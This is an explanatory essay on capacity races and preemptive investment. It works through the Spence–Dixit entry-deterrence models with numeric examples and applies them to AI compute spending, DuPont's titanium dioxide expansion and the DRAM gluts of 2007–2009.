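# Capacity Races in AI Compute: Preemption, Overbuilding and Safety

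## How early investment can shape competition

In a capacity race, firms build factories, ships, power stations or data centres ahead of demand, partly because of what their rivals are building or might build. Economists have studied such races since the 1970s, mostly in heavy industry. The current one is in compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. As with earlier races, the question is why a firm would build capacity before it has the customers.

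A firm may build capacity ahead of demand for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A plant can take years to build, so a firm that waits for signed orders will fill them late. One big plant often costs less per unit of output than two small ones, so in a growing market it can make sense to build the big one before demand is high enough to fill it. A firm may also build early to influence its rivals, since its existing capacity can change what another firm thinks is worth building. It may invest for that effect even where the plant alone would not justify the money.

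The effect works only if the first firm can't easily reverse its investment. A *sunk cost* is money that a firm cannot recover, such as most of the price of a specialised factory once it is built. A *commitment* is a step that is costly to undo and so changes what rivals expect the firm to do. A price is a weak commitment because a firm can change it quickly. Ellison (2022), in *Strategic Investment*, a set of MIT lecture slides, counts product design and advertising as strategic investments alongside factories because they also have sunk costs and lasting effects.

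Firms can use commitment to keep a rival out or to get ahead of one. *Entry deterrence* means investing so that a potential rival expects to lose money by entering. *Preemption* means investing earlier than a firm would if it had no rivals, in order to build before they do. The same plant can serve both purposes, but deterrence in the basic theory depends mostly on the plant's size, while preemption is about timing.

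### Rational, excessive or idle

Arguments about whether an industry has too much capacity tend to mix three claims that need separate evidence.

- Building is rational for each firm. Given what it expects its rivals to do, the firm does better by building than by holding back.
- The total is too large for society. This is *overinvestment*: building more, or earlier, than would maximise total benefit to society, whether or not anyone uses the capacity.
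- The capacity will later stand idle. This is a forecast about demand. Idle plant is the visible form of a *glut*, which is capacity that turns out to exceed demand at prices covering its cost. A plant can also run day and night through a glut while its owner never earns back what it cost.

Whether a firm was right to build, whether total capacity is excessive for society, and whether plants sit idle are separate questions. A firm can be right to build even when the total is excessive, because it counts every customer it takes from a rival as a gain, while for society that customer has only changed supplier. Excessive capacity can still run full if two firms each built a plant where one would have served the market more cheaply. An idle plant is weak evidence that building it was a mistake, because the owner may have correctly weighed the chance of a slump that then happened.

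### A worked example

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms deter entry by holding enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if they leave some of it idle until a rival enters. In his account, the spare capacity deters rivals because the established firm would respond to entry by using all of it, pushing the price down until the newcomer lost money.

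Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1980, started from the idea that an established firm's early decisions shape what an entrant expects, and asked which threats the entrant should believe. The Nobel Prize committee (2014), in its background paper on the economist Jean Tirole, credits Dixit with the first proper analysis of this problem because he ruled out any threat that the established firm would not want to carry out once the entrant had arrived. Game theorists call an equilibrium that passes this test *subgame-perfect*.

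The game has two stages. First the incumbent, the firm already in the market, installs capacity that a potential entrant can see. Then the entrant decides whether to come in, and both firms choose how much to build and sell. The incumbent can add capacity at this stage but cannot remove any. The numbers below fit the version with straight-line demand in Machado's lecture notes, *The Spence Dixit model*, from Carlos III University in Madrid.

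Suppose the price equals 100 minus the total number of units that the firms sell. Running cost is 10 a unit, and a unit of capacity costs 30, so a firm that has not yet built faces a full cost of 40 a unit. If firm A sells *a* units and firm B sells *b*, firm B's profit is

(100 − *a* − *b* − 40) × *b* = (60 − *a* − *b*) × *b*

which is largest when *b* = (60 − *a*) / 2. Firm A's problem is the mirror image. If they move together, each must be giving its best reply to the other, and the only pair that works is 20 and 20. The price is 60, each unit earns 20 over its full cost, and each firm makes 400.

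If firm A moves first and installs 30 units, firm B's best reply is (60 − 30) / 2, or 15 units. The price falls to 55 and each unit earns a profit of 15, so firm A makes 450 and firm B makes 225.

Firm B can expect A to sell all 30 units because A can't recover the money it spent on capacity. Once that capacity is installed, A compares the extra revenue from each sale only with the running cost of 10. On that basis it would like to sell 37.5 units when B sells 15, so it uses all the capacity it has. If A could return surplus capacity for a full refund, it would cut back to 22.5 units. B would foresee this and build more, and the two firms would end up back at 20 each, leaving A 50 worse off than it is without the refund.

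To keep B out entirely in this set-up, rather than just make it smaller, A would need 60 units, at which point the price only just covers full cost and A makes nothing. A can keep B out with less capacity if B must also pay a fixed cost to enter, whatever its size. If that cost is 100, B would still make 125 against 30 units, so it would enter. Against a capacity of *K* units, B's profit before the fixed cost is ((60 − *K*) / 2)², which falls to 100 when *K* is 40. B can then at best break even, and the usual assumption is that it stays out. A sells its 40 units at a price of 60 and makes 800, more than the 450 it would make by letting B in. A monopolist with no potential rival would have installed 30 units and made 900, so A gives up 100 in profit to keep B out.

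Forty units is also the most A can credibly threaten to produce. Once B has entered, A will again consider only running costs, and the two firms' best replies meet at 40 units for A and 10 for B. Any capacity A holds beyond 40 units would sit unused after entry. B can work this out, so it ignores the extra capacity.

A lower fixed cost, such as 25, shows the difference between Spence and Dixit. Firm B would now stay out only if it expected A to sell at least 50 units. Following Spence, A installs capacity for 50. If B stays out, A sells 45 units at a price of 55, leaves five units of capacity idle and makes 525, more than the 450 it would make by letting B in. But if B enters and sells 10 units, A would earn 1,600 over its running costs by selling 40 units and only 1,500 by selling 50, so it sells 40. B then makes 75 after its fixed cost, and A makes 100 after paying 1,500 for capacity. B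 can foresee this, so the idle capacity doesn't deter it, and A would have done better to install 30 units and let B enter.

Repeating the calculation with different fixed costs gives three kinds of outcome. Ellison recounts that the economist Joe Bain had named them in 1956.

| Firm B's fixed cost | Firm A installs | Firm B | Firm A's profit | Bain's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 30 | enters with 15 units | 450 | accommodated entry |
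| 100 | 40 | stays out | 800 | deterred entry |
| 144 | 36 | stays out | 864 | deterred entry |
| 225 or more | 30 | stays out | 900 | blockaded entry |

A can deter B only when the fixed cost is in the middle range. When it is low, no believable amount of capacity will keep B away, and when it is high, A can ignore B.

In the deterrence case, with a fixed cost of 100, firm A builds ten more units than an unthreatened monopolist would, solely to keep B out. This is not overinvestment. All the units are used, and buyers pay 60 instead of the 70 that the monopolist would charge. The last unit cost 40 to provide and was worth 60 to its buyer, so society would gain from still more capacity, up to a total of 60 units. In Spence's version, by contrast, the idle units cost 150 and produce nothing.

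Buyers can do even better over a longer horizon. The Nobel Prize committee describes a model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which two firms take turns fixing their output for two periods at a time, in a market with room for only one. If the firms care enough about future profits, the survivor has to keep its output above a monopolist's to keep the other out. As the firms give those profits more weight, the survivor's output approaches the level of perfect competition.

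### When spare capacity can still deter

Firms never leave capacity idle in Dixit's model, but that result depends on the model's assumptions. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, cites a 1985 article by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer in which idle capacity reappears when demand has an unusual shape that makes a firm want to sell more when its rival does. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Deneckere and colleagues, 2000) finds that an incumbent may hold idle capacity in a model where firms need time to build and then compete on price.

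Growing demand matters more in a young industry. *Demand Growth and Strategically Useful Idle Capacity* (Robles, 2001) models a market over two periods, with higher demand in the second. An entrant may accept a loss in the first period because, once it is in the market, the incumbent no longer has the advantage of moving first. To keep it out, the incumbent needs enough capacity to make entry unprofitable over the two periods combined. If demand grows fast enough, this is more capacity than the incumbent wants to use in the first period, so some of it sits idle until the second. The threat is credible because the incumbent would use that capacity later.

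Robles had Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, in mind. In his 1945 antitrust ruling against the company, Judge Learned Hand described its method as "progressively to embrace each new opportunity as it opened" and to have new capacity ready for every newcomer. It is unsettled whether many firms behave this way. Robles lists three studies that found firms using idle capacity to prevent entry and two that found otherwise.

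Uncertainty about demand can discourage firms from investing early to deter rivals. *Entry Deterrence by Timing rather than Overinvestment* (Huberts, Dawid and colleagues, 2015) cites research in which high uncertainty makes deterrence less attractive and leads incumbents to accommodate rivals instead. This is presumably because a plant big enough to deter a rival in a strong market would lose a lot of money in a weak one. A firm unsure of demand also has reason to wait and learn more before building.

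### When it pays to build less

Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole showed in 1984 that whether a first mover should build big depends on how the firms compete after entry, and on whether the first mover intends to keep the rival out or accept its entry.

In the worked example the firms choose quantities. When A sells more, B's best reply is to sell less, so building more raises A's profit even though B enters. If instead the firms compete on price and A's investment lowers its running cost, A cuts its price, B cuts its own in reply, and both earn less. An incumbent that expects B to enter anyway therefore does better with a smaller investment, which keeps its costs higher and the price war milder. To keep B out, the same incumbent would invest heavily so that B expects a fierce price war. Ellison uses the customary nicknames for the two ways of accommodating a rival: a "top dog" builds big to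 crowd the other firm, and a "puppy dog" stays small to avoid provoking it.

When an investment directly helps rivals, even a firm trying to deter entry has reason to invest less. In the lecture accompanying his slides, Ellison (2022) gave the example of a burrito restaurant whose advertisements make people fonder of burritos in general. Greater local demand makes a second burrito shop more likely to open, so a restaurant worried about competition advertises less.

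Textbooks call these cases over- and underinvestment relative to what the same firm would build without the strategic motive. This benchmark differs from total benefit to society, as the 40-unit example showed. Whether companies compete on quantity or price also matters when applying Dixit's result to data centres. If scarce capacity limits how much each company can sell, the worked example is a fair guide. If companies have spare capacity and compete on price, a large early investment may mostly intensify price competition.

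### A lone builder

The best-known version of the argument as applied to AI comes from David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He was making the case by August 2024, when he discussed it on the 20VC podcast (*Sequoia's David Cahn on AI's $600BN Question*, 2024). In his essay on capital expenditure, *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn asks how fast readers would build if they knew for certain that AI would matter as much as the internet and they controlled the only AI company in the world.

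If a company had no competitors, Cahn says, "You would take your time." It would wait for some revenue, see how liquid cooling performs and change its designs accordingly, and put new power plants in the right places, with data centres near them and near fibre-optic cables. It would not commit to several years of construction at once, because the models and chips keep changing and the buildings have to change with them. Cahn concludes that the dispute over AI spending is about speed, not magnitude. Someone can believe fully in the technology and still think that companies are building too early.

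Cahn attributes the rush to build AI computing capacity to competition between companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were defending a cloud computing business that he put at $250 billion, and each time one of them escalated, the others had a motive to follow. Land, electricity and labour were scarce, so a company that held back could expect a rival to take them. Smaller firms felt this pressure even more strongly. Cahn also suggests a defensive motive close to Spence's. If only companies that can survive large write-offs can afford to take part, he writes, overbuilding "may be perfectly rational" for those that can.

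This is a thought experiment with no model or data behind it. It omits that a lone firm certain of demand would also have a reason to hurry, though a weaker one, because it would lose a year's income for every year it waited. Cahn's position at Sequoia also matters, because the firm backs start-ups and he says openly that the building boom amounts to a subsidy for start-ups that rent the capacity.

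Huberts and colleagues modelled an incumbent and a potential entrant in a market where demand moves at random, typically around a rising trend. Each firm can invest once, choosing both when and how much. In a growing market the incumbent cannot keep the entrant out for good, but it can delay entry by adding capacity, which lowers the price and makes entry less valuable for the time being. The threat of entry therefore makes the incumbent build earlier than it would alone, and it also builds less because the market is still small. This supports Cahn on speed, but the effect on size is the opposite of that in the worked example, where the threatened firm built 40 units and the lone firm 30.

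The result depends on the incumbent being able to make a small early investment. If the size of the investment is fixed, the entrant invests first. In the model, each firm also invests only once and always runs at full capacity, whereas cloud companies add data centres year after year. Within the model, the race hurts the firms and also leaves total benefit lower than a planner choosing the date and size of investment could achieve. Huberts and colleagues suggest that a government could narrow the gap by charging a lump sum for a licence to invest, which would lead firms to wait longer and build larger plants.

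## Titanium dioxide: building plants ahead of rivals

Titanium dioxide is the white pigment that makes paint, paper and plastics opaque. In the 1970s the American chemical company DuPont set out to build enough capacity to supply most of the growth in US demand for it. The public record of this plan is unusually detailed because the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought a case against DuPont in 1978 and put the company's internal papers into evidence. The FTC's decision in *E. I. DuPont de Nemours & Co.* (1980) quotes them at length.

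Titanium dioxide is a small part of the cost of making paint, and no substitute works as well, so buyers cut back little when its price rises. *Preemptive Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Ferrara, puts the drop in sales from a 10% price rise at about 3%. Efficient plants were also very large, so one new plant could supply several years of growth in demand.

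### Where the cost lead came from

The oldest way to make titanium dioxide pigment is to treat ilmenite, a cheap, low-grade ore, with sulfuric acid, which leaves about three and a half tons of waste for each ton of pigment. A newer process uses chlorine on a purer ore, rutile, and leaves half a ton. Only DuPont knew how to run the chlorine process on ilmenite at commercial scale. Its engineers had a plant ready for trials at Edge Moor, Delaware, in 1948 but took until 1951 to overcome its problems.

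For most of the next twenty years this knowledge was worth little. After prospectors found large rutile deposits in Australia, the processes cost about the same to run, and DuPont itself opened a rutile plant in California in 1964. Around 1970 rutile ran short and its price rose sharply, while new federal pollution rules forced producers using sulfuric acid into an expensive clean-up. According to the FTC, DuPont's cost was then about 16 cents a pound and its competitors' about 21. In the Ferrara slides' breakdown for 1972, however, the acid process cost 20% more than DuPont's but the rutile process only 2% more. DuPont also gained from having bigger plants, since doubling the size of a chlorine plant cut unit costs by about 14%, against 7.5% for an acid plant.

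### The plan to take the growth

In early 1972 DuPont had about 30% of the US market, and its managers were planning a modest expansion. By May its pigments department wanted a much larger one. It forecast that US demand would grow 4–5% a year, from 713,000 tons in 1971 to between 1 and 1.1 million tons in 1980. The department argued that DuPont could capture most of this growth and hold 56% of the market by 1980 and perhaps 65% by 1985. DuPont's executive committee agreed in principle the same month. The department justified the larger plan by pointing to rivals' troubles, including two abandoned rutile plants, but the FTC noted that most of these changes had happened before managers drew up the smaller plan. The managers seem to have changed their minds about how far to exploit DuPont's advantage.

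DuPont planned to enlarge its plants at Edge Moor and at New Johnsonville, Tennessee, and to build a third, which it eventually sited at De Lisle, Mississippi. The plan would raise its capacity to about 750,000 tons a year by 1980, more than the entire United States had used in 1971. The company also kept its technology to itself, and in 1974 it refused a licence to National Lead, its largest competitor.

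Pricing was the most disputed part of the plan. In 1975 a DuPont task force wrote that the 1972 strategy seemed to have been to set prices that would pay for the company's expansion but "limit competition's ability to expand". Rivals announced price increases in 1975, 1976 and 1977, but each time withdrew or reduced them when DuPont would not match them. In *Entry Prevention Through Strategic Capacity Expansion And Pricing*, Rosenbaum used market and cost data to argue that the cost leader could have held the price low enough to stop its rivals from expanding. It is less clear whether DuPont did so. The FTC concluded that DuPont priced partly to deter rivals, but that weak demand may have pushed prices below the level needed to deter anyone.

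DuPont announced the third plant in November 1973, eight months before its executives approved the first $8 million of an estimated $165 million. In May 1974 Kerr-McGee, which had about 6% of the market, announced a plant in Mobile, Alabama, but it postponed the plant indefinitely in October 1975. National Lead also announced a plant but had not begun building it by 1979. No other producer had started a new titanium dioxide plant in the United States since 1970.

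### The plan meets a slump

A recession hit in late 1974, and by mid-1975 the industry was running at about 70% of capacity. The De Lisle plant now had to compete with several other DuPont projects for scarce cash, so the task force compared building it with holding market share. The figures are in the Ferrara slides.

| Option in 1975 | De Lisle opens | DuPont's share in 1985 | Rivals' new capacity, 1975–81 | DuPont's discounted cash flow, 1975–84 |
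|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold market share | postponed | 43% | 160,000 tons | $14 million |
| Grow, early opening | late 1978 | under 55% | 110,000 tons | $53 million |
| Grow, later opening | end of 1979 | 55% | 50,000 tons | $73 million |

Each option was worth more to DuPont the less its rivals were expected to build. Managers told the executive committee that the market would support a big plant now but not later. They expected the De Lisle plant to reach full capacity in a little over three years if DuPont went ahead, and in about five if it waited until the end of the planning period. They thought rivals would solve their cost problems within ten years, and sooner if something encouraged them to expand. The committee chose to continue.

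Demand did not recover as forecast. Americans used about as much titanium dioxide in 1977 as in 1972, and most of the acid plants that DuPont had expected pollution rules to close stayed open. DuPont's share reached 43% in 1978, against a planned 51.8%. The company shelved a second production line at De Lisle and delayed the plant's opening from 1977 to 1979. DuPont had planned to take only the market's growth, but because the market had not grown, the 80,000 tons it added to its yearly sales came from competitors.

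By late 1977 managers were considering mothballing the new plant once it was finished. DuPont kept building because it had already spent or committed $140 million of the $182 million authorised, so delaying would have saved little even though its forecast had failed. The same sunk cost had made its plan believable to rivals.

### Preemption or just a cheaper producer?

A company with the lowest costs in a growing market would expand even if it ignored its rivals' plans. *Capacity Expansion in the Titanium Dioxide Industry* (Ghemawat, 1984), the standard academic study of the case, tries to separate this motive from preemption, and the Ferrara slides go through the method. DuPont's task force expected long-run prices to be about 3% higher if the company grew, because fewer rivals would have built plants. Ghemawat combined the growth plan's plants and sales with the lower long-run prices of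 the plan to hold share, to estimate what growth would be worth if DuPont gained nothing from keeping its rivals small.

The result depends on DuPont's discount rate, the yearly return it required on its investments. At 13.2% or more, growth without the price gain is worth less than holding share. At 19.6% or more, growth is worth less even with the price gain. DuPont chose growth, so its rate must have been below 19.6%. If the rate was between 13.2% and 19.6%, the choice made sense only because DuPont expected to keep rivals from building, and the price gain would have been worth more than $42 million.

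The slides treat a rate in that range as almost certain because the safest corporate bonds were paying 7.3–8.8%. But at a rate near 8%, growth would have been the better plan even with no effect on prices. Ghemawat's conclusion therefore holds only if DuPont demanded a return on a new chemical plant at least four to six percentage points higher than those bonds paid. A premium of that size is plausible for a risky project, but it is an assumption.

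Ghemawat also modelled why the larger firm would be the one to build. In his model, two firms compete on price and buyers want a fixed amount. The numbers here are invented to fit his formulas. Suppose buyers want 6 units and will pay up to 10 for each, and running costs are zero. The large firm can make 4 units and the small firm 2, so both sell their full output at 10 and earn 40 and 20. A new plant would make one more unit and cost 2.2.

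If the small firm builds the new plant, there is spare capacity and the firms undercut each other. The small firm's expected income rises to 22.5, which more than pays for the plant, and the large firm's falls to 30. If the large firm builds first, it still earns 40 and the small firm earns 16. Building a plant would then raise the small firm's income only to 18, a gain of 2 that doesn't cover the plant's cost of 2.2, so it stays out. The large firm pays 2.2 for a plant that adds nothing to its income because otherwise its income would fall by 10. Existing plants could already serve every buyer, so for society the new plant is pure overinvestment.

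DuPont's position was less extreme, because it expected its plant to serve new demand. But in the model, a firm with no cost advantage may still preempt a smaller one.

### Why the FTC dismissed the case

The FTC dismissed the complaint in 1980, upholding an administrative law judge's ruling. It accepted most of the facts its staff had alleged. It described the documents as a "remarkably clear blueprint" for capturing most of the growth and thought DuPont was close to monopoly power. But attempted monopolization also required conduct that unreasonably excluded rivals, and the commissioners found none.

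The FTC's commissioners gave several reasons for dismissing the complaint. Nobody had shown that DuPont's 1972 demand forecast was unreasonable, and the De Lisle plant was no bigger than it needed to be to run efficiently. DuPont's prices covered its costs. It had legitimate reasons to announce its plans early, because customers were worried about shortages and the plant needed environmental permits. It also had no duty to license a process it had spent years developing. The FTC's staff conceded that each of these steps was lawful by itself but argued that the combination was not.

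The staff said the plan made sense only if it ended in monopoly. The commissioners replied that a producer with DuPont's costs would have gained from expanding even if it could not raise prices later. Ghemawat's calculation suggests otherwise, although both could be right about the law. The commissioners added that the plan would not necessarily be illegal even if DuPont could earn back its early sacrifices only by keeping rivals from expanding. They argued that forcing DuPont to build a smaller, less efficient plant would penalise better technology and cost buyers money. They left open a future case if DuPont became an entrenched monopolist and economies of scale or other efficiencies could not justify its position.

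The commissioners also considered Spence's model and decided it did not fit, because DuPont had not planned to hold capacity idle as a threat. DuPont's plan is closer to Dixit's version, in which capacity deters rivals because its owner would use it.

### How often firms build to deter

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because the entrant never appears. In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, Lieberman (1987) looked for it in 38 chemical products by estimating how established producers and newcomers decided when to invest, and by examining individual cases. An established producer building to keep others out should invest differently from a newcomer, which has no position to defend. The two groups generally behaved alike, and established producers rarely built excess capacity to deter entry.

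This is good evidence against Spence's kind of deterrence as a common practice, at least in chemicals. It is weaker evidence against DuPont's kind, which a test for excess capacity could miss because DuPont meant to fill its plant by taking the market's growth.

Lieberman (1987), in *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied how incumbents invested in 39 chemical products after a new firm entered. In concentrated industries, incumbents invested faster after a newcomer entered, but held back to make room when another incumbent expanded. Neither pattern appeared in less concentrated industries. A newcomer to a concentrated industry was therefore right to expect incumbents to invest more quickly in response, but that expectation had not kept these newcomers out.

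*Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (Cookson 2018) uses data that most researchers lack, on plans to open American casinos, including plans that failed. Existing casinos expanded when someone planned to open one nearby, but only when its opening was uncertain. This is the best evidence that they expanded to deter entry, because a casino that only wanted to compete better with a new neighbour would have most reason to expand when the neighbour was certain to come.

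The average casino expansion was 2,300 square feet and was associated with a 6.8 percentage point higher chance that the rival's plan would fail. Part of this association may arise because owners were more willing to expand when the rival's plan already looked weak. Cookson also says that deterrence works especially well when the newcomer faces other large barriers. A modest expansion may be enough to stop a casino project that is already in difficulty, but a strong chemical company with its own plants is harder to discourage.

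### What deterrence needs

A deterrent threat has to be believable, and DuPont's was because De Lisle would have been cheap to run once built and the company had little reason to leave it idle unless demand was very weak. An announcement alone was less of a deterrent. Kerr-McGee announced its plant six months after DuPont had made its own plan public, and shelved it during the slump of 1975, when DuPont was still going ahead. The slump makes it hard to say how much De Lisle influenced that decision, but DuPont's planners thought Kerr-McGee would build if DuPont cancelled.

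A firm with lower costs than its rivals can set a price that funds its own expansion and discourages theirs. In 1972 DuPont estimated that it earned a 29% operating return on its titanium dioxide investment and that its competitors earned between 3% and 12%, so a price that paid for DuPont's expansion left them with little reason or money to expand. In Ghemawat's model, size can replace a cost lead, but only if the smaller firm could not profit from another plant. DuPont would have found it much harder to discourage an equally efficient rival with plenty of money.

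Demand must also grow no faster than the leader can build. DuPont could hope to cover growth of 4–5% a year with two enlarged plants and one new one. If demand had grown at several times that rate, customers would have turned to other suppliers, and prices would have risen until those suppliers could afford to expand. But growth can also be too slow, because a big plant needs buyers soon after it opens. DuPont's managers thought De Lisle had to run at a high rate within three to four years to cover its costs.

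### Several rich firms and no cost leader

DuPont's strategy would be unlikely to work in AI compute, where several well-funded firms are committing money at once and none is a clear cost leader. Low prices do not stop a rival from expanding if it can pay for new capacity out of its other businesses, and no firm can take all the growth if the others can build just as cheaply.

The Ferrara slides contrast Ghemawat's model with one by David Kreps and José Scheinkman, in which two firms choose capacity at the same time. Their market shares converge, and neither gains the lead DuPont wanted. The slides present Ghemawat's version as the better fit for titanium dioxide because DuPont publicly announced De Lisle before building it. When several companies announce large projects within months of each other, the simultaneous model is probably the better guide.

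DuPont's planners predicted that if the company held back and nobody else led, prices would rise during a shortage, several rivals would expand without coordinating, and by the early 1980s there would be too much capacity and falling prices. This forecast supported their case for building their own plant, but it is still reasonable for a market where each company can see the shortage but cannot control how much capacity the others add.

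Keeping newcomers out is also a weaker motive when there are several established firms. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022), in *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy*, explain that every incumbent benefits when a newcomer stays away, whichever of them paid to deter it, so each has a reason to leave the expense to the others. Together they may spend less on deterrence than would maximize the industry's profits. This counts against Cahn's suggestion that the large AI companies overbuild partly to shut out weaker firms, and they are more likely to be building to compete with each other.

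If so, Lieberman's concentrated chemical industries are a useful comparison, because an established firm in those industries cut its investment when another expanded. Cahn describes cloud companies investing more when a rival does. A firm has reason to hold back if it expects a rival's new plant to fill the market, but it has reason to build as well if it expects demand to exceed what both can supply.

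## Memory chips: the race to open the next factory

While DuPont raced against weaker rivals with higher costs, memory chip makers have more often raced against companies about as strong as themselves. More than once, they have built so much capacity that some of them went bankrupt. Their main product is DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. AI processors need a lot of it, so decisions about memory factories affect how fast anyone can build data centres.

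### Why chip factories invite races

Memory factories, or fabs, have to be large to be efficient. Lee's history of the industry, *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (2015), puts the cost of the smallest efficient plant at $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004. A new fab takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI. A company therefore has to guess demand years ahead and then add a large amount of supply at once.

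The plant also loses value quickly. When the leading makers began producing 4-megabit chips in volume, each sold for about $40, and within four years the price was about $2. A company that opens its fab late misses the years of high prices. It also starts learning the new process late. Many chips come out faulty at first, and the share of good ones rises only with practice.

Buyers treat one maker's standard DRAM as a substitute for another's, so they choose on price. The company with the lowest cost per bit can profit at prices at which its rivals lose money, and companies lower that cost by building bigger plants or installing newer equipment. Intel launched the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970 and left the business in the 1980s, when it could not match Japanese makers' costs.

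### How a race uses up the gain from being first

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, asked when two identical firms would each adopt a new technology if its cost fell over time. Waiting saves money, but a firm earns more while it is the only one with the technology. Neither firm can commit to a date in advance, and each sees immediately when the other adopts.

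This example uses invented numbers that fit the version of the model in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016). Suppose a new type of plant costs 100 today and its cost falls by about 18% a year. Two firms also discount future money by about 18% a year. A firm earns nothing from the new chip until it builds, then 20 a year while it is the only producer and 8 a year once both have built.

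Solving the model means working backwards from the second firm's decision. Once one firm has built, the other can earn only 8 a year, so it waits until the cost of a plant falls to 20, about eight years from now. Waiting another year at that point would save it about 8 in interest and falling costs, the same as the income it would lose. Its gain is 4 in today's money.

A firm certain to go first would apply the same test to an income of 20 a year. It would build after about three and a half years, when the plant cost 50, and gain 13. But both firms would rather have 13 than 4. If A plans to build then, B can gain almost 13 by building slightly earlier. A can foresee this and plan to build earlier still, and so on.

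| First plant opens after | Cost of the plant then | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 50 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 years | 61 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 years | 74 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.1 years | 80 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 year | 82 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The date stops getting earlier at 1.1 years, because a firm that went any sooner would do better by following. The leader has lost 9 of its 13 to the race, and the follower has gained nothing. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, describe this as entry much earlier than a monopolist would choose. Society gets some benefit from the race, since buyers get the new chip more than two years sooner, but the model doesn't count their gains.

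At 1.1 years, both firms would be better off if the first plant came later. Each is willing to build then only because, if it waits, the other will build. The worst outcome is that both build at once, which would cost each firm 32 at that date. Steg shows that this risk disappears if the firms can react to each other almost instantly.

Chip makers can't react that quickly. By the time a company learns of a rival's fab, it may already have spent half the cost of its own. The model therefore explains why firms build early better than it explains why they all build at the same time, which is what caused the memory gluts.

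The result also depends on there being two firms that each invest once. Fudenberg and Tirole found that with more firms, the race does not generally leave leader and followers equally well off. With two firms and only a small advantage in going first, both may wait and adopt late. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that add capacity repeatedly while demand grows at random, and finds that under many realistic conditions the race doesn't use up the gain. If demand is volatile enough, the firms in the model build at the same time, on the date best for society. Demand for memory is very volatile, but memory makers' record is very different from this prediction.

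### The glut of 2007 to 2009

The leading DRAM makers have tended to lose their position during slumps. American companies cut investment in the downturns of the 1970s, while Japanese companies kept adding capacity and took the lead. Samsung Electronics of South Korea overtook the Japanese in the same way and led the industry from 1992 until at least 2015. According to Lee, Samsung's DRAM division invested 4.7 times as much a year between 1993 and 2000 as the average of the four largest Japanese makers. Samsung was also first to move to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which makers cut chips, which lowered its cost per chip.

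Investing in a slump worked for Samsung because it had cash when its rivals did not. Its new plants were ready for the next boom, and it used the profits from that boom to keep building through the following slump. A company that had borrowed to build could not do the same.

In 2006 the other makers had money too. Personal computers sold better than expected, and Samsung had switched some DRAM lines to flash memory, which Apple wanted for its iPod Nano. The resulting DRAM shortage made every maker profitable, and Powerchip of Taiwan reached an operating margin of 43% in the last quarter of the year. Microsoft was about to release Windows Vista, which analysts expected to at least double the memory in a typical computer. Elpida, the main Japanese maker, said it aimed to overtake Samsung after 2010 and planned four new fabs with Powerchip. Taiwan's banks and investors put about $25 billion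 into the island's DRAM companies.

Windows Vista did little to raise demand for memory chips. By April 2007 prices were close to the cash cost of making a chip, and by the second quarter most makers except Samsung were losing money. Most of them kept to their investment plans anyway. Samsung, which had cut back on DRAM in an earlier slump, this time raised its output by 31% in a year.

Makers also increased supply by trying to cut costs. A finer manufacturing process fits more chips on each wafer, and the move from 70 to 60 nanometres raised output by about 30%. This was a sensible way for a single company to reduce its losses, but when all of them did it, prices fell further and each had to cut costs again.

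The price of one standard chip fell from a high of $2.29 in 2008 to $0.58 by the end of that year. The industry lost about $10 billion in nearly seven quarters, and Taiwanese companies bore 42% of the loss. Powerchip was the first to announce a capacity cut, in September 2008, and others followed. TrendForce (2009), a market research firm, estimated that world capacity fell by nearly 20% and Taiwanese capacity by about 29%.

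In *The DRAM crash of 2008*, Hutcheson blames the financial crisis rather than a capacity race. Prices fell at a rate of only 4% a quarter between January and August 2008, but 40% a quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September. The crisis does explain the collapse at the end of 2008, when customers stopped buying and banks stopped lending. But most makers were already losing money in the second quarter of 2007, before the interbank lending market froze that August. Overbuilding probably caused the losses, and the financial crisis made them fatal for companies with heavy debts.

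### Outlasting a rival

Korean and Taiwanese newspapers called the episode a "chicken game", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A more exact economic model is the *war of attrition*, in which each firm bears losses, hoping another will leave the market first.

Suppose two identical makers each lose $100 million a quarter while both remain in the market. If one leaves, the survivor can expect profits worth $1 billion. Staying another quarter is worth the cost if the rival has at least a 10% chance of leaving in that time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm leaves with that probability every quarter. The first exit then takes about five quarters on average, and the expected losses equal the expected prize. As in the preemption model, competition uses up the gain, but here the waste comes from firms leaving too late.

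Firms can also fight this kind of war over who enters a market first. *Strategic Real Option Exercising and Second-mover Advantage* (Dai, Jiang and Wang, 2022) models a business in which later entrants benefit from what the first one did. Each firm waits for the other to go first, and both enter too late. This hasn't been the usual problem in DRAM, where the first company to master a new process gets a cost advantage.

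In 2008, Samsung made money at memory prices that lost money for the other makers. A weaker firm that was sure its rivals would outlast it should have left at once, but the weaker companies had reasons to stay. A fab's construction cost is sunk, so the fab is worth running while the price covers materials and labour. There was also a chance that demand would recover. And a company that cut its investment expected to fall further behind on costs.

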